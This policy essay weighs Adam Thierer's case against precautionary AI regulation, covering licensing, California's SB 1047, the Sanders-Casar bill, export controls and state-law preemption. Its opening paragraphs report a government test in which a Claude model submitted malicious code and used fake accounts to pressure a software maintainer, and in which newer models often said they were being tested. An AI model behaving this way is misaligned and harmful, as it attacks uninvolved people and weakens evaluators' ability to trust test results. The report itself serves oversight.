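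The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, describes a more concrete case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked no less often. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

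The test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off, so it does not show how the model would behave for ordinary customers. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. This conduct is a long way from human extinction, and nobody knows how far off a catastrophe might be, but the test does show that harmful conduct by an AI system is no longer a distant prospect.

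### Laws for uses, not for models

Thierer wants the law to govern how people use AI and what results from it, rather than how developers build models. As a commentator quoted in the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* puts it, "targeted law handles specific abuses". A fraudster who clones someone's voice with AI is still committing fraud, whichever model made the recording. This approach suits general-purpose technology because, as Thierer points out, the same software can translate languages and produce deepfakes, so a limit on the software to prevent deepfakes would also take away the translations.

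The rule is weaker where a single misuse could kill thousands of people, since punishing the culprit afterwards would not undo the deaths. It also works poorly where the harmful conduct comes from the model itself, as in the British test. A court could hold the operator liable, but the developer may be the only one who can fix the cause.

The pause letter of March 2023 broke the rule because it applied to training, whatever the model was for. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on large-scale risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if they did not agree quickly. Thierer thought this futile, and noted that Britain published a plan that same month to "turbocharge growth" through AI and put £900 million into research computing and a new supercomputer. No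 major laboratory paused, which supports his prediction about a voluntary pause but is weaker evidence that a law with penalties would fail.

Under a licensing system, a company would need an agency's approval to train or release a powerful model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licences and a new agency to a Senate committee in May 2023. Thierer objects that this would put the burden of proof on developers. He quotes a legal scholar's description of a related proposal, under which they would have to "affirmatively demonstrate that their technology is not harmful". An agency need not require that much, and could ask only for the results of specified tests, much as the FDA did with 23andMe. But any approval process is easier for a company of OpenAI's size than for a newcomer, which is a good reason to be wary when large companies ask for one.

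Thierer had already opposed a milder idea in 2014, the legal scholar Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission. The commission would have advised other agencies, legislators and courts, and at first would not have written rules. Thierer's preference for the courts is harder to justify here than for licences, because advice does not stop anyone from experimenting. It makes most sense if one expects an advisory body to gain stronger powers later.

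Among other things, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. The companies did not have to wait for approval. Thierer had complained since that spring that the administration planned to regulate AI without waiting for Congress. At a 2024 congressional hearing on "White House Overreach on AI", he called for a national framework that would build on the internet policy Congress had made in the 1990s.

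Thierer's complaint about bypassing Congress concerns who should make the rules, and Congress could have met it by enacting the same reporting duty. Such a duty is much weaker than precaution as he defines it. It would also have given officials some of the evidence they need to make the "compelling case" he demands. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have gone further. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

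Under Thierer's rule, the bill regulated the wrong thing, because it imposed duties based on a model's size and cost before anyone had used the model. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, saying the bill did not consider whether anyone would use a system in a high-risk setting. But the bill required no licence, and its duty of reasonable care resembles the negligence law Thierer relies on. The main difference is that California could have enforced the bill's safety duties before a disaster.

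Open weights are a harder case for the rule. Some safety researchers want developers to pass tests before they publish the weights of a frontier model. Thierer's rule would let developers publish freely and punish people who misuse the model. His colleague Mark Dalton goes further, arguing in the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) that fear of open models is giving China an advantage. But publication is irreversible, and irreversibility is one of Thierer's own conditions for precaution. Even if a company withdraws a dangerous model from its own servers, it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

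### The Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that combines most of what Thierer opposes. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

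People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and say offending companies would face the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

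In their R Street Institute article, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman object to the prison terms, the open-ended pause and the new department. They warn of damage to growth, security and free speech, and cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. They also argue that the bill contradicts Sanders's earlier proposals to give the public a share of AI companies' profits, since a pause would shrink those profits. They suggest his real aim may be government control.

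The argument about motives is weak, because someone can consistently want AI companies to be safe first and then to share what they earn. The downsides of a pause are a better argument, but they cannot settle the matter without some estimate of the risk of not pausing. A system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", as the sponsors put it, would be as catastrophic as anything Thierer's exception was meant to cover.

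The bill's definitions are more open to criticism. According to the sponsors' summary, a system counts as superintelligent if it can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The best models of 2026 already match people at many kinds of work, and models can already deceive, so the ban might reach products now on sale. However, Casar says he does not want to pause all AI and hopes for medical breakthroughs.

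Sanders answers the objection about foreign rivals by pointing to the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would direct the government to seek similar agreements on superintelligence. Thierer and Thielman think this may be a threat to restrict countries that don't join.

### Export controls against Anthropic

Thierer has also criticised a Republican administration for interfering with AI. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public only that week. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and even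 Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic said the order did not specify the security concern. Ten days earlier, President Trump had created a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official explained the order by saying the company had responded recklessly to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5.

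Thierer and Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the order "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem". In the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), they warned that arbitrary and unexplained controls would make companies delay new models. This is consistent with Thierer's 2023 study, where he wanted export controls to target clearly hostile countries such as Iran and North Korea. The study also cited a warning that rules against foreign nationals could drive researchers abroad.

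Anthropic instead concluded from the episode that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a statute would answer the complaint about arbitrary and unexplained orders, but it would also come close to the licensing that Thierer rejects. Without one, however, an alarmed government is likely to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

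### Radical optionality and dynamism

Two months before the order, Winter and Bullock (2026) warned in *Radical Optionality* that an unprepared government might regulate AI harshly and incompetently. They treat Thierer's permissionless innovation as one of several options, alongside strict precaution and attempts to predict what rules AI will need. They share much of his outlook. They blame excessive regulation for holding back nuclear power, think governments are bad at predicting technology and reject the strict precautionary principle.

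They object that confidence in the market usually depends, often implicitly, on doubt that AI will become very powerful. Few people would let private buyers freely acquire nuclear weapons, and AI that transformed the economy might have military uses of similar importance. Some regulation would then be unavoidable. Waiting for clear evidence of danger would not work, because governments need years to hire experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers.

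Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation now while preparing to regulate well later. They would spend almost without limit on this preparation. If AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, they argue, a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless could still be worth its cost. Their plan would burden taxpayers far more than developers, so it avoids most of Thierer's complaints about blocked experiments. Thierer could reply that officials tend to use whatever powers they have, and Winter and Bullock give this some support by observing that regulatory regimes are hard to change. Their case is strongest for building expertise and gathering information, which can also help a government decide to leave a technology alone.

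Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, concedes even more to Thierer. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman in 2023, took her framework from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), a book Thierer had recommended. Postrel contrasts dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, with stasis, which values stability and control. Toner sees stasis in Bostrom's surveillance proposal, in the hope that only a few projects will build advanced AI, and in the 2023 campaign for licences. She helped run two workshops on licensing that summer, and their conclusion was that it was not feasible, at least at that time.

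But she argues that faults in these solutions do not remove the problems. A world in which AI had killed or disempowered everyone would not be dynamic, however much the machines invented. Nor would a world in which a few people used AI to take power and keep it, so preventing a catastrophe by concentrating power would also be a failure. Thierer's own values therefore give a reason to worry about advanced AI, and his arguments about treaties and surveillance do not address that concern.

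Toner admits she has no full solution. She favours transparency, whistleblower protections, independent audits and technologies that defend against other technologies. She also values open models, though she wants some precaution before developers release the weights of frontier ones. Thierer recommends voluntary standards and audits, so the two could agree on much of this list. They would more likely disagree about a developer that refuses to take part, because only a law could compel it to disclose its risks before anyone is harmed.

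## State AI laws and the case for federal preemption

Valid federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution, which is called preemption. Congress can therefore replace the states' AI rules with a national standard. It can also impose a moratorium on those rules, with or without a replacement. Thierer would accept either, because he thinks the states are importing the precautionary rules he opposes in Europe.

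### The patchwork argument

In *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, and Thierer reported that American legislators had introduced about 1,000 AI bills in little more than four months, the vast majority in the states. Thierer made much the same case to a House subcommittee that September in his *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025).

The case for preemption starts from the fact that AI services cross state lines. A company that trains a model in California and sells it nationwide cannot cheaply build a different version for each state. Each state may define "artificial intelligence" or a "high-risk" use differently and require its own paperwork, so the duties add up. Thierer calls the result a patchwork. The burden is heaviest for small firms, because much of the cost is the same whatever a firm's size. If complying with one state's law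 requires $100,000 of legal work, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales and 0.001 percent for one with $10 billion.

Thierer adds that the strictest large state ends up setting the national rule. Companies can't afford to leave California or New York, so they follow those states' rules everywhere, and people in other states lose the benefit of lighter ones. He says all this slows American firms while they compete with China.

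The argument that the strictest state effectively sets the rules for the whole country partly undercuts the claim that duties add up. If a company can satisfy every state by obeying the strictest one, the other 49 add little. Costs grow with the number of laws only where the laws conflict or require different paperwork. Conflict and strictness also call for different remedies. Any single national standard, even a harsh one, would end the conflicts, but only a lighter one would address the complaint that California's rules are too strict. Thierer wants a light national standard, and the patchwork argument supports making it national but not making it light.

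The claim about small firms fits some laws better than others. California's SB 53 applies most of its requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large companies also dislike the patchwork. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that it was hard to imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules. Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president helps fund a political committee that campaigns for preemption.

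The part of the argument about China is the least developed. Neither the article nor the testimony estimates how much state laws would slow American developers, and a Chinese company that sells in California must obey California's law too.

### Bills and laws

Most bills never become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. The Institute for Family Studies reportedly put the year's total at 136 out of 1,136 bills, or 12 percent. Frazier and Thierer like some of the 1,000 bills, such as proposals to study how governments use AI and a Montana law protecting a "right to compute".

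But a low count doesn't prove that the burden is light, because a single California law can change how every major developer works. Nor would a high count prove that it is heavy, since even fifty laws creating study commissions would require nothing of developers. The provisions of the most prominent bills are a better guide.

Virginia's HB 2094 would have regulated high-risk AI systems, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025. Texas legislators considered a similar bill, then passed a much narrower one, TRAIGA, which mainly bans building or using AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed eleven days after Thierer's testimony, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. Frazier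 and Thierer had objected to the bill's proposed annual third-party inspection and predicted that, if other states copied it, developers would need different auditors in different states.

Illinois has since passed a frontier law as well. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The patchwork is therefore fairly consistent, although reporting to three governments is still more work than reporting to one, even when the reports are similar.

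However, the patchwork of state AI laws is growing. Mills (2026) notes in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that since October 2026 Connecticut has required employers to say in certain layoff notices whether AI was involved. Such laws apply to ordinary employers as well as AI developers.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It concerned "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, where these systems unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex or another protected trait.

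The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out separate duties for developers, who make these systems, and deployers, who use them. Both had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. The law presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if it gave deployers the information they needed to assess the system, published a summary of its high-risk products and reported discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering them. It presumed the same of a deployer that ran a risk-management programme, completed an impact assessment and reviewed each system every year. Deployers also had to tell people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal to a human where feasible.

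An impact assessment is a company's written account of what a system is for, what could go wrong and what the company is doing about it. In an audit, someone, often from outside the company, checks the system against a standard. Thierer calls both "cumbersome and confusing" and objects that companies must do them before anyone has shown harm. He would rather governments enforce existing civil-rights law against companies that discriminate. If governments must require assessments and audits, he wants the rules to be federal.

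His objection has some force, because even deployers whose systems treat everyone fairly would have to do the paperwork. But an impact assessment would sometimes provide the evidence a rejected applicant needs to sue under civil-rights law.

Frazier and Thierer also complain that terms such as "consequential decision" and "reasonable care" are too vague. They write that the meaning of reasonable care in developing models "should not fall to trial courts to puzzle through". This is an odd complaint from Thierer, since reasonable care is the standard in the negligence law he relies on.

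Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, shared many of these worries. He signed the Act but warned about its "complex compliance regime" and asked Congress to preempt laws like it. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, and that summer they delayed the Act's start from February to June 30, 2026.

In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the Act, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. The department argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. This differs from Thierer's argument, since a uniform national law could have the same fault. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the state's attorney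 general agreed to hold off enforcement, and that the court's order also covered any replacement.

Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It had passed the state senate by 34 votes to 1 and the house by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. From January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human review. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first law was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time".

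Colorado's retreat from the Act supports Thierer's view that it was badly designed, but gives less support to claims about economic damage. The Colorado Sun opinion article *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) cites an estimate that the law could cost the state $5.5 billion in output and put 30,000 jobs at risk. Because the law never took effect, nobody can check that projection, and nobody learned whether impact assessments reduce discrimination.

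Colorado's narrower AI law still faces opposition. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed that summer. Mills reported in October that enforcement was still on hold.

### The ten-year moratorium

Thierer called the moratorium he proposed in May 2024 a "learning period", during which policymakers would study AI before deciding what rules it needed. A year later, the House of Representatives included a ten-year version in its budget bill. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain that the House version would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

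The text exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI, including by streamlining licensing and permits. States could also keep requirements that federal law imposed or that treated AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job, and they could charge reasonable fees on equal terms. A general ban on deceptive selling would therefore have survived, but most of Colorado's Act would not.

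Even supporters of the moratorium had trouble saying which state laws were general enough to escape it. Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name, and in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer praised it for stopping states from using new rules on those systems as "backdoor AI regulation". To be safe, a state would probably have had to write a law that also covered human loan officers.

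Opponents objected that Congress would stop the states from regulating AI without acting itself. RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025) argues that preemption would be easier to understand if Congress were working toward its own framework. Frazier and Thierer reply that consumer protection, civil rights and product defect law would still apply, and cite the internet policy of the 1990s as a precedent. This is a reasonable answer for fraud, but it doesn't cover duties that exist only in AI laws, since no general statute requires a developer to publish a safety framework for a frontier model.

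Ten years is also much longer than the two-year limit Thierer proposes for new technology laws. The same reasoning should apply to a federal law that prevents regulation.

Companies already cope with differing state laws on privacy, insurance and product liability. The moratorium would have left those laws in place, including many states' general privacy laws and each state's own law on suing for injuries. Thierer can answer that ordinary liability law requires no advance filings and is broadly similar from state to state. But his preferred remedies also vary by state, so he needs to show that AI-specific laws add much more to companies' costs.

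Just Security published an argument that the moratorium probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Thierer relies on Congress's power over interstate commerce. That power is broad, but in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court held that Congress may preempt state law only by regulating private parties and may not order states not to legislate. A national standard for developers would more clearly meet this test than a moratorium alone.

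### States as laboratories

Americans often call the states "laboratories of democracy" because one state can try a policy while the others watch. This should appeal to Thierer, who thinks people learn mainly by trial and error. Colorado looks like an example, since it tried an ambitious law and then reconsidered it, while Virginia and Texas chose differently.

Thierer replies that states could still pass and enforce general laws, and that states stop serving as laboratories for policy when one or two large ones impose their experiment on everyone. He could add that a company has to obey a law, whereas customers can choose whether to try a new product. His point about large states is strong for rules on training models, since a developer can't train one model for California and another for Ohio. It is weaker for rules on using them, since Colorado can require a Denver employer to explain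 why it rejected an applicant, and employers in Ohio can keep hiring as they did before.

The moratorium would also have let states experiment with relaxing rules for AI, but not with stricter AI-specific rules. Frazier and Thierer praise Utah's AI office, which relaxes rules for companies that agree on safeguards with the state, and the moratorium's exceptions would have protected laws of that kind. If policymakers are to use a learning period to find out which rules work, some states need to try them.

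### How much influence Thierer had

Thierer proposed the idea behind the moratorium early and put it before people in a position to act on it. In addition to his 2024 essay, he lists among his own writings a filing that the R Street Institute (2025) sent to a House working group in April 2025. The filing argued for a learning period. The committee that had set up the working group approved the ten-year moratorium on May 14, less than six weeks later. This record doesn't show that the committee adopted the idea because of him.

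Other people had reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein argued separately in Lawfare in June 2024 for preempting state laws on model development. Congress had also used a moratorium before, on internet taxes in 1998, and technology companies were lobbying hard for relief. Polis backed the AI moratorium, and the Democratic governors of Connecticut and New York complained about differing state rules. Thierer quotes all three governors, but their agreement with him doesn't show that he persuaded them.

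### The split on the right

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected to the moratorium. Her state had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, that shortened it to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and people's likenesses. Thierer welcomed the compromise in an article on June 30, 2025, writing that it "Offers a Path Forward". Blackburn abandoned the deal the same day, saying that Congress should pass protections for children online first. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

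The White House continued to pursue the idea. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls "a more limited version", under which federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds. In December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones and threatened to withhold some broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs the courts or Congress. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

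Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also opposed the president on preemption, arguing that it would protect technology companies at the expense of children and states' rights. He proposed AI protections for Florida days before Trump signed the order. Republican states want AI laws too, although Thierer titled a July 2025 article "Don't Let Blue States Control Our AI Future". Conservatives who distrust large technology companies see state law as a defence against them, while Thierer sees it as a barrier to competition and free speech.

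By June 2026, the White House was reportedly considering a deal that might have satisfied Blackburn, in which technology companies would support several online safety bills in exchange for some preemption. Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow opposed it in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). They argued that the bills would violate free speech and privacy, and that the deal might bring only "Swiss cheese" preemption, with many gaps. Thierer was urging the companies to reject something they wanted, which is some evidence that he does not simply argue their case.

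### The House draft and the midterms

That month, a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. It would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal version. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

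The draft addressed the complaint that Congress would leave a gap. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still opposed the draft because it would prevent states from going beyond the federal rules if new dangers appeared. The three-year limit partly addressed that concern.

Thierer had told Congress in 2025 that the line between development and use was a helpful way to divide federal from state power. The draft shows that this line would remove little of the patchwork of state laws. Colorado's new law mostly concerns use, as do most state rules on chatbots and deepfakes. Frazier and Thierer want Congress to preempt many laws on commercial uses as well, including local bans on pricing algorithms. So when Thierer says that governments should regulate uses rather than models, he means mainly through general laws, and he would leave states little room to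 write special rules for AI.

In July, Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier models. It would require independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In the R Street Institute's review of the results, Thierer predicted that they would spend more time on investigations than on working with the White House, and that comprehensive federal AI legislation was unlikely. He expects the states to pass more laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, to begin regulating robots and to attach more conditions to data centres. Juan Londono is more hopeful. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026), written for the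 Cato Institute, he argues that the threat of a presidential veto could push Democrats who want strict rules towards a lighter law. Such a deal requires both sides to prefer a compromise to no law at all, and Democrats who like what the states are doing have less reason to compromise.
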